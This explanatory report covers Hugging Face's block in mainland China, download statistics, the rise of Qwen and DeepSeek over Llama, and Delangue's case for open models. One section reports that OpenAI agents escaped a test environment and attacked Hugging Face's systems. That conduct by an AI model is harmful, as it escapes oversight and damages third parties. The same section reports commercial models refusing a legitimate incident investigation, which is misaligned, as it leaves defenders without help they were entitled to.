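# Hugging Face and Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek

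## The Hugging Face Hub and its block in mainland China

Hugging Face is an American company whose website, the Hub, is the main place where developers share AI models. Anyone can upload a model for others to download, run and build on. Chinese language models have led the Hub's downloads since the summer of 2025. Most belong to the Qwen family, made by the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. The other well-known Chinese maker is DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. China blocked the Hub in 2023, so people in mainland China need a workaround to reach the site where these companies publish their models.

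Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot start-up. It grew after releasing Transformers, a free software library that lets programmers load a model from the Hub, adapt it and test it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that people commonly call the Hub the GitHub of machine learning, after the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announces the chipmaker's agreement to buy the company, puts the Hub at more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face's own documentation lists 1.5 million datasets, so the totals are only a rough guide to scale.

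A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, even if the maker keeps everything else private. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models, applies the term to any model whose weights are available on the Hub, regardless of the licence or how little the maker discloses. "Open source" in the strict sense also requires openness about the training data, which has become rarer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

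Developers also make new models from existing ones. They fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), compress it to fit a smaller machine or convert it to another file format, and upload the result. A tag on the Hub links the new model, called a derivative, to the original, called its base model. For example, a model made from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B carries the tag base_model:Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B. Counting these tags shows roughly which models other developers build on, but the Hub's records are often incomplete, so Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to trace derivations. Lambert and Brand exclude copies converted for use on personal computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but they still attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to spam.

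### What counts as a download

Lambert and Brand define a download as any HTTP request (a message asking a website for something) to the address that hosts a model's files. Hugging Face uses a narrower rule because a large model may consist of dozens of files. The Hub counts only requests for certain "query files", by default a small settings file called config.json, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Every request for that file adds one to the total, including a HEAD request, which asks for a file's details without fetching its contents. Checking whether a stored copy is up to date can therefore count as a download.

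Much of this traffic is automated. Software teams run tests whenever they change their code, and these tests often download a small model. The tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a tiny Meta model called OPT-125M, which Longpre and colleagues found hardly anyone uses. Lambert and Brand also point to bots and repeated downloads of the same files, and they think automated downloads inflate the counts for small models most. This is a major caveat to the download figures, because models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads they track.

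Researchers can only partly clean the download figures. Longpre and colleagues, four of whose nine authors work at Hugging Face, had access to the company's internal logs. They count one download per user per day, and in many comparisons they exclude downloads made more than a year after a model's release. Lambert and Brand first used monthly figures from Hugging Face and then public totals. They removed anomalous spikes from the data up to 10 July 2025 but not from the later data, which cover the months in which Chinese models pulled ahead. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

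The public download totals can also fall. In June 2026 a user of Hugging Face's forum, in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, showed that the all-time count for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 to 18.0 million in five days. The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen from 6.7 to 6.0 million. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew of the issue and was working on it, but gave no cause.

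The count also misses other use. A company that downloads a model once and then serves it to ten thousand employees from its own machines adds one download. Cloud providers that keep their own copies for customers add few, and a download from another platform adds none. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these gaps but defend the measure because the other usage data they could find show the same trends.

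### The block of 2023

Hugging Face was trying to attract Chinese developers when the Hub first became inaccessible in mainland China. It had opened an account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, in November 2022, started a Chinese-language blog in April 2023 and appointed a head for China. On 8 May 2023, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported that the Hub would not load. Service returned soon afterwards. The Hub was down again by 12 September and still down in mid-October, according to *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development*, an anonymous article published in the newsletter ChinaTalk under the name L-Squared.

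Hugging Face confirmed the accessibility issues in China on 20 October. The news site Semafor quoted a spokesperson as saying that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now" (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

The spokesperson did not specify which regulations. Neither Matsakis nor L-Squared found an official explanation, and both present their reasons for the block as inference. The most likely candidate is China's regulation of generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies the state's existing limits on speech to public AI services, and it requires services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Hub offered many models and live demonstrations that had not gone through this process. The regulation's start date fits the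 September outage well but the May outage poorly, unless the May outage was an ordinary fault or an early trial of the block. L-Squared also suggests that Beijing wanted to steer developers towards Chinese platforms, which the same regulation encourages.

The best record from the time comes from a Beijing engineer who wrote on Zhihu as Johnson7788. He posted almost daily from 12 September to 8 October, ran network diagnostics and concluded that the block came from the Chinese side. He then called and emailed one government office after another, and each sent him elsewhere. He told the national centre for cybersecurity emergencies by email that training models had become almost impossible.

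L-Squared expected the block to hurt some users more than others. Companies and universities often have legal access to a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country, but individual programmers and beginners often do not. One programmer had recently had three years' salary confiscated after using a VPN. Separately, draft security rules would have barred firms with consumer AI products from training on material that China blocks and from building on foundation models whose makers had not filed them with the regulator.

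One Zhihu user predicted that in AI "we will inevitably be behind". Judging by the Hub's charts, that forecast failed within two years. But the charts don't show what happened to students and lone programmers, because the top models come from well-resourced companies, the group that L-Squared thought least exposed.

A few weeks after the statement to Semafor, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face had taken down several models that let users generate the voice of Xi Jinping singing. Gorwa and Veale had identified two of them, named "XiJinPing_Singing" and "WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4" (Winnie the Pooh is a mocking nickname for Xi). A co-founder personally removed one of the models, arguing that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software and that Hugging Face's own terms forbid impersonation without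 consent. Yet 404 Media found models on the Hub that did much the same with the voice of Joe Biden, then the American president. This is good evidence of uneven enforcement but weak evidence of Chinese pressure, since somebody may have complained about the Xi models and nobody about the Biden ones.

The block on the main Hugging Face site very probably persists at the end of 2026, but the evidence for this is what users and software developers write about it. Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?*, a page meant to answer this question with live measurements, showed no verdict on 30 November because the service had paused its checks. Users in the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China* report that the block has spread to hf.space, the separate address for small web applications where visitors try out models. That address had long been open in China. According to the reply in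 the thread, no formal measurement supports these reports.

### Mirrors and ModelScope

Developers in China still get the models, most commonly through a one-line change to HF_ENDPOINT, the setting that determines which site Hugging Face's tools download files from. They change it to the address of hf-mirror.com, a mirror (a second site that serves copies of another site's files), and most existing scripts then work as before. HF-Mirror's operators describe it as a public-benefit project and ask for donations.

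To download models that require registration, such as Meta's Llama 2, users must get past the block at least once. The mirror does not handle log-ins, so they must first obtain permission and an access token from the official site.

Hugging Face has helped to keep this route open. Early in 2024 the mirror's maintainer, padeoe, complained in *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录* (a record of fixes for several bugs) that newer versions of the company's tools sometimes ignored HF_ENDPOINT. He worried that the company had little reason to care, since it had stopped promoting the setting. Hugging Face fixed the fault in less than a month. Wauplin (2024), in *Fix HF_ENDPOINT not handled correctly*, credits padeoe's instructions for reproducing it, which use the mirror's address.

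The mirror is not a dependable substitute for the Hub. The developer of pyVideoTrans, a video-translation program that uses hf-mirror.com by default, reports frequent failed downloads, timeouts and rate-limit errors ("429 Too Many Requests"). He first recommends using a VPN or proxy to reach the official site. The software described in Uni-Mol's *Weights* tries Hugging Face first and switches to the mirror if that fails. At least one other public mirror, Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站*, works through the same setting.

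The main alternative inside China is ModelScope, a model-sharing platform that Alibaba set up in November 2022. Xinference's *Download Sources* explains that the program automatically fetches models from ModelScope when the computer's language is Simplified Chinese. ModelScope was small when the block began. According to L-Squared, it had just over 1,000 models and 45 million total downloads by the end of July 2023. The Hub then had over 200,000 models and served more than a million downloads a day, so ModelScope's total equalled about six weeks of downloads from the Hub.

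L-Squared's explanation is that Chinese technology companies do not like to put their models on a competitor's platform. Baidu's rival site also required contributors to use Baidu's own programming framework, which few developers preferred. Three years later, 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese technology press, still found no Chinese equal of the Hub. It quotes OSChina, the company behind the code-sharing site Gitee, as warning that complete reliance on a single foreign platform puts China's supply of AI tools at risk. The dependence OSChina describes is real, though the company has a competing platform to sell and is preparing to list its shares.

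That dependence largely explains why Chinese labs publish on a site their home users cannot open, although this too is an inference from their situation, not something the labs have said. The developers they want to reach abroad use the Hub. Many popular tools load models from it by default, and a base model's derivatives collect there. The Hub has also appealed to DeepSeek and other rivals of Alibaba because Alibaba does not own it. The block barely hinders the labs as publishers, since a company with a lawful VPN can upload directly, and padeoe shows that uploads work even through the mirror.

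### How the block affects the counts

The Hub's statistics don't include downloads from ModelScope. They count downloads made from the Hub through a VPN, but these appear to come from wherever the VPN's server is.

Hugging Face and the maintainer of hf-mirror.com have not documented enough to establish whether downloads through the mirror are included in the statistics. Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers when the Hub serves a file. If the mirror passes every request for config.json on to the Hub, every download counts. The working uploads prove that it relays some traffic. But if the mirror keeps a copy of the file and serves later requests from it, the Hub registers only the first request. Olah, a mirror program that anyone can install on their own server, stores pieces of a file as users download them and can use them to answer later requests. A mirror could also store the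 large files but check with the Hub each time whether its copy is current. Each check would count as a download even though the Hub had not sent the model.

In their cleaned figures, Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. If the logs identify users by network address, thousands of people using one mirror could be counted as a single user.

The Hub doesn't count downloads from ModelScope, so its figures understate use inside China. If Chinese developers favour Chinese models, the figures understate downloads of Qwen and DeepSeek more than those of Llama. An unknown share of the downloads the Hub does record also comes from China, through VPNs and perhaps through the mirrors.

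## How Qwen and DeepSeek overtook Meta's Llama

Developers who adapt open-weight models tend to start from the same few families, and the most popular family has changed twice since 2023. In December 2023, models from the French start-up Mistral, chiefly Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, were the base for 57% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand recorded. Meta took the lead in 2024. It released Llama 3 in April and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and by August its share of new derivatives had reached 44%.

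Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and developers began to switch. DeepSeek followed with V3 in December and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and its success drew other Chinese companies to the Hub. Hugging Face (2026) reports in its spring survey that Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many as before. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, the same month as Meta's Llama 4.

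Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. Qwen alone passed Llama in September, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. The exact dates are uncertain because the first crossing came within three weeks of when Lambert and Brand stopped removing anomalous spikes from their data. The later gap is harder to attribute to such spikes, since by March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million. Over those six months, Llama gained about 150 million downloads and Qwen gained more than 600 million.

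Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to a peak of 69% in February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Llama's share that month was 11%. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's steadier level since May 2025 at 40% or more. They also date Qwen's lead as a base model to June 2024, but they attribute that month's figures to spam, and Llama led in the second half of that year.

### Small Qwen models and large DeepSeek models

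Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes. The Qwen3 generation alone includes 66 models. Six of the small ones, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, slightly more than the combined 32.8 million of six rival organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models under 10B parameters, which can run on a good laptop or a single graphics card.

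DeepSeek publishes a few very large models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models above 250B, the only size class in which Lambert and Brand found no clear lead for Qwen. Most people use such a model through a company that runs it for them, which adds little to download counts on the Hub. This use is visible on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many providers and measures the traffic in tokens (short pieces of text). V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of open-model tokens there in June 2025. Their share had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026, when the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released in December.

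OpenRouter's data cover only the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its user base is limited and it is skewed towards models that developers cannot easily reach elsewhere.

But DeepSeek also ranked ahead of Qwen in their own count of Hub downloads, which excludes repeat downloads on the same day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek's account had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's had 4.6%. This suggests that much of Qwen's lead in the raw counts comes from the same users and programs repeatedly downloading the same small models. Repackaging may also have hidden some of Qwen's use. The largest share, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that converts other developers' models for use on personal computers.

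### Why the Chinese models pulled ahead

Quality is a plausible cause. On Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, seven months before the downloads crossed. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choose the best model by default. In July 2025, after a run of releases from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the programmer Simon Willison concluded that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs. However, the models at the top of such rankings are mostly very large, while most downloads are of small ones, so the rankings explain DeepSeek's success better than Qwen's.

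Meta's Llama 4 also did poorly. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had peaked at 37.4% in January 2025, but after Llama 4's release it fell to zero by August. In May 2026, Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. The lists included sixteen older Llama models but no Llama 4 model. Developers were already adopting Qwen2.5 months before Llama 4 came out, so Llama 4's failure cannot have started Qwen's rise, but it left Alibaba without a strong American competitor when Qwen3 appeared.

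Chinese labs also tend to use simpler licences. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* covers 178 Chinese models above 20B parameters from the first seven months of the year. Of these, 59% use the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article about the survey on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Both licences allow anyone to modify and sell the model. Among American models of that size, 29% use one of these licences, 41% have custom terms and the rest state no clear licence. These figures describe 2026, a year after Qwen overtook Llama. Lambert and Brand also credit Llama 3's earlier success partly to a permissive licence, so licensing probably played a minor part in Llama's decline.

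Ngor Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, puts more weight on price. Chinese labs charge far less than their competitors for access to their best models, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps the labs improve their models, which then attract more users. Price may well explain the traffic on OpenRouter, where the six most popular models in the summer of 2026 all came from Chinese organisations, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙), an article about companies trying to cut their AI bills. But price can't explain why someone downloads Qwen instead of Llama, because both are free.

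The best explanation for Qwen's downloads is that Alibaba offers models in sizes that suit almost every machine and replaces them often. Meta had also offered a range of sizes, which Lambert and Brand count among the reasons for Llama 3's success, but it then released little for a year. A gap that long hurts a developer on the Hub, because Hugging Face finds that interest in a model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

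### Why the published shares differ

Published estimates of China's share of downloads range from 17% to 56%. Longpre and colleagues give 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States. Hugging Face's spring survey gives 41% for China, and daily.dev's summary of the survey, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives 36.5% for the United States. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads for China and 723 million for the United States out of 2.04 billion, or about 56% and 35%.

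| | Longpre and colleagues | Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2024 to August 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Models counted | All types, if created in the period | Not stated | About 1,500 language models from known organisations |
| Uploaders with no known country | Included, with 57.6% of downloads | Not stated | Left out |
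| Chinese share | 17.1% | 41% | 56% |
| American share | 15.8% | 36.5% | 35% |
| Chinese downloads per American download | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.59 |

Uploaders with no known country account for most of the difference between the first two estimates. Longpre and colleagues attribute 33.8% of downloads to unaffiliated users and 23.8% to international or online groups, which leaves 42.4% for uploaders with a known country. China's 17.1% is 40.3% of this remainder and the American 15.8% is 37.3%, close to the spring figures. The match may be partly luck, since the two periods overlap by only about six months. But Hugging Face also attributes about half of all-time downloads to uploaders with no clear location, while its 41% for China and the reported 36.5% for the United States leave only 22.5% for everyone else. It must therefore have excluded many of these uploaders or assigned them to a country.

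Lambert and Brand find a larger Chinese lead partly because they count only models that generate text. This leaves out image generators and the older American models for search and classification that still attract many downloads. They also count repeated downloads, which favours small Qwen models. The longer period they cover does not explain the difference, since their totals for March 2025 and March 2026 give China 62% and the United States 32% for that year alone, which is even further from the spring survey.

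Shares can differ even within a single research project. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports shares for popular new models of 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States, and attributes them to the study by Longpre and colleagues. These figures probably come from the project's public dashboard, which uses the Hub's public counts instead of the cleaned internal logs.

China leads in all of these counts. Longpre and colleagues' estimate is the best guide to the Hub as a whole, and Lambert and Brand's to competition between language model makers.

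In August 2026, Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of its open-weight models in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Hugging Face's own figure for Qwen was 2.045 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. That is about five times Google's total and nine times Meta's, while Alibaba's figure makes the ratios seven and thirteen. Hugging Face's figure covers seven months, so a longer period cannot explain Alibaba's extra billion. Alibaba probably included downloads from other platforms, such as its own ModelScope.

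Counts of derivative models vary just as much. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included.

### Later in 2026

The number of Qwen derivatives has kept growing. It was 151,448 in the summer survey, as quoted by Constellation Research, or 4.7 times the number for Llama. Developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. The total had passed 170,000 by the autumn survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), according to a Chinese press summary, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

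American companies now build on Chinese models even at the largest sizes. Most of the models above 100B parameters that they released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reports. But these versions include copies that a company has only compressed, converted to another format or tuned for its own chips. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many such conversions and no original model of that size. Some American companies do train Chinese models further. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of Composer, which the coding company Cursor fine-tuned from a large Chinese model.

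The United States has few original models of that size. The summer survey lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large, and Thinking Machines Lab's 952-billion-parameter Inkling. The largest Chinese release each month had at least 754 billion parameters, while the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months.

Western companies have since returned with smaller models. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model of similar size, a day later. By the autumn survey, Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million. Earlier in the year, the whole Qwen family had averaged about 290 million downloads a month.

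Thinking Machines attracted more attention in November with Inkling 2 Mini. The model has about 26 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, and it passes the text through some of its layers three times to get more out of them (merve, 2026, *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup*). It collected 6,921 likes in 13 days, a record for a Western model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, had set the overall record with more than 13,000 in its first month.

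The number of likes a model gets is a poor guide to how much it is used. In the summer survey, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had about 60 downloads for every like, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an older model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning, had about 300,000.

### Does Qwen dominate the Hub?

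Interconnects' claim that Qwen's recent models "totally dominate any HuggingFace metric" is fair for new derivatives and for raw downloads of language models, but wrong for the Hub as a whole. A single model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about three quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. None of the 25 most downloaded models in that period came out in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022.

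华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the Hub's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those under 1B parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100B for 1%. A lead in total downloads is therefore mostly a lead in small models, and is weak evidence of which large models people prefer.

In May 2026, an American model had the most downloads in four of the seven size classes listed in Lambert and Brand. Llama 3.1 led at 7–9B and at 50–100B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models led at 10–50B and 100–250B. Qwen led the two smallest classes and DeepSeek the largest.

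To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count among models in size class b at the same age. A score of 1 means that a model has as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its class had at that age. The score uses tenth place instead of an average because one extremely popular model can raise an average far above what is normal for the class.

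GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.19 after 7 days and 20.31 after 180, so its popularity outlasted its launch. The score is high partly because few models of its size have been popular. It had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while the runner-up in its size class had 6.1 million. Among models with 1–5B parameters, that total would not have reached the top ten.

Lambert and Brand see the scores of GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as a sign that American models remain popular relative to their size. Two models are weak evidence, and some large Chinese models also scored very well. GLM-5, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 20.21 after 30 days and 7.43 after 90. The metric can also understate the popularity of models that catch on slowly. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the monitoring period, but by late May 2026 its 16 million downloads put it fourth in its class.

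## Delangue's argument about China and American open models

Clément Delangue, the French co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that the United States could lose its lead in AI as a whole because its top labs have stopped sharing their research. He sees China's lead in open models as an early sign of this shift.

Delangue initially worried about censorship and concentration of power. On a French podcast in late 2024, he said that China was quickly taking the lead in AI and warned of the risks of building applications on Chinese models, according to ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*. DeepSeek's model, for example, would summarise the history of the 1980s but stop when a user brought up Tiananmen Square. Delangue said that if China became by far the strongest country in AI, it could spread cultural values that Western countries might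 not want. He wanted AI "distributed among all countries", without one or two far ahead of the rest.

By mid-2025 he was talking more about cost and speed. American labs each pay separately for expensive training, he argued in a June interview, while Chinese labs such as DeepSeek share the expense by releasing their models. That is how TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025) summarises his point. He gave the fullest version in an essay for VentureBeat, a week after the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed open models. The argument has four steps:

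1. Open research speeds up AI development across a whole country, because experiments become cheaper and each team can build on the work of the others.
2. The United States led in open AI between 2016 and 2020, when Google, OpenAI, Stanford and others published the methods behind today's models. Its later lead in AI grew out of that work.
3. American companies now offer their best models only through chatbots and APIs (connections that let a customer's software use a model without access to its weights), while Chinese labs publish theirs.
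4. If this continues, the United States may fall behind "in AI altogether".

In September 2025 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan unveiled an open model with 560 billion parameters. According to Wccftech's *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry* (2025), Delangue responded on X that the heads of American AI companies should get together and share the science behind their models.

On CNBC on 3 August 2026, he said that Chinese labs already dominated open models, while American labs were "building in silos". He added that he would not be surprised if China began to dominate at the frontier (among the most capable models, open or closed) "either by the end of this year or next year". Quartz mentions only the earlier date in its opening line, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027. The forecast is also cautious, since he said only that this outcome would not surprise him.

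### The use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Delangue cites the investigation that followed as an example of why open models matter.

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that the models refused because the records contained working attack code and the models' safety guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on its own machines. Delangue told CBS, "We defended ourselves with an open model."

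Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the exposed credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advised other security teams to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident", according to SC Media.

The case is good evidence that security teams benefit from a model they control, and it supports Delangue's prediction that open models will do well in the cybersecurity market. But it provides little evidence about China. The commercial models refused the work, so the case can't show whether GLM-5.2 would have done it better. Both of Hugging Face's reasons for using GLM-5.2 would also apply to an American open-weight model that was capable enough and didn't refuse. American companies could also reduce refusals by relaxing their guardrails for verified security teams, although those teams would still have to send their data to an outside company. And one investigation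 can't show whether a country's labs improve faster when they share research, which is Delangue's main claim.

### Does openness cause the lead?

The first step of the argument has a gap, because anyone can download an open model and Chinese openness therefore also helps American companies. Delangue himself complains in his essay that American start-ups build on Chinese models. American labs can also study DeepSeek's papers while keeping their own methods secret, which should help them stay ahead. Openness can favour one country only if some of the benefit stays there, and Delangue does not explain in the essay why it would. One possible reason is that engineers move between local labs and take unpublished know-how with them.

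The history is also ambiguous, because American labs led when they were open but have stayed ahead in the six years since, mostly with closed models. Delangue could reply that the damage takes years to appear, which may be true but makes the claim hard to test.

Another explanation is that labs publish their models because they are behind. Few customers will pay for a closed model that is worse than a competitor's, but many will try a free one. This gains the lab users and a reputation. A leading lab has more to lose by giving its model away.

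OpenAI's releases fit this explanation. In August 2025 it published the weights of GPT-OSS 120B, and two days later it launched GPT-5, which it kept closed. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-OSS 120B scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Meta's releases also fit. It gave away Llama for years, but when it produced a model close to the frontier, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it offered access only through an API.

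The Chinese evidence is mixed. According to Hugging Face's spring survey, Baidu and MiniMax had favoured closed models before DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. They seem to have copied a strategy that had worked for a competitor. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but has kept some of its larger models closed, including the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max. But Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 even though it was ahead of its Chinese competitors. The model scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had come out three weeks earlier.

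Sharing may still have helped the Chinese labs catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Kimi K2.5 scored only two points lower. This fits Delangue's cost-sharing argument. But Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months after GPT-5, and later models usually need less computing power to reach the same level. Epoch AI also labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

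Both explanations are probably true. Chinese labs publish because they are behind, and publishing helps them catch up. If so, openness explains how China closed much of the gap better than it explains how China would take the lead, because a Chinese lab that reached the frontier would have the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to close its models.

### How far behind are the open models?

American models still lead in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

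Delangue is therefore right about open models, where China is about three months ahead of the United States on this measure. Western companies have begun to do what he asked, but their best open models have not caught up with China's. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several of these companies released open models within a week in early October.

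Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models are similar. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Hugging Face's autumn survey puts it at two to five months on a composite ranking called AI World, according to 凤凰网. The real gap is probably longer, because these comparisons rely mostly on released models and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out.

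The gap also depends heavily on the task. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 69%, according to the autumn survey, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most of the open models tested scored below 10%.

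A composite score hides differences this large, which is one reason Interconnects considers such scores a poor guide to the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake. Once the best models solve most of a test, the others can catch up on it even if the leaders have moved on to harder work. The science result is thus a serious problem for the forecast, because it suggests that open models have nearly caught up on the kind of coding that labs have worked on for years, but not on newer and harder tasks.

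In an interview with Turing Post, Delangue said that comparing open weights with a closed API is like comparing an engine with a car, because the company behind an API may add tools and combine several models. This is a fair point. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one popular index scores Claude Fable 5 as a complete system with fallbacks. The gap is small on DeepSWE, which gives every model the same surrounding software. But better tools are unlikely to account for all of a gap between 13% and 63%. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Delangue's own forecast, which can only come true if people can compare Chinese models with the American frontier.

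The best support for the forecast comes from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The research group METR measures this by how long each task takes a skilled person. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in:

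log₂(1.74) ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7 months

That would be around August 2027, counting from September 2026, when Mozilla published the figures. This date is within the period Delangue gave, but small errors in the two growth rates would move it a lot, and Mozilla finds that the gap resets with each round of releases.

Raschka's figures for individual models also partly support the forecast. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, and it did not lead to an open model at the frontier.

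For China to take the lead by the end of 2026, a Chinese lab would have to release a model better than Claude Fable 5.2 within four weeks, which is very unlikely. A Chinese model could plausibly reach the frontier in 2027, but "dominating" would mean staying ahead across many kinds of work, which looks much less likely given the science scores.

### Hugging Face's interest and the sale to Nvidia

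Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument because Hugging Face's business depends on people publishing models. The company had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2026, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

Delangue has the same interest at stake in his views on regulation. He compares model weights to steel, APIs to engines and finished applications to cars, and wants the strictest rules for the cars. Under his approach, an AI hiring tool would have to obey employment law whatever model it uses. The Next Web calls this argument self-serving because it would leave alone the part of the industry that Hugging Face serves. The comparison is also weaker when a person runs an open model directly, because there is no application company for a regulator to hold responsible.

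Delangue may still be right. His 2024 warning about censorship concerned models that Hugging Face itself distributes, so he was hardly promoting his own site.

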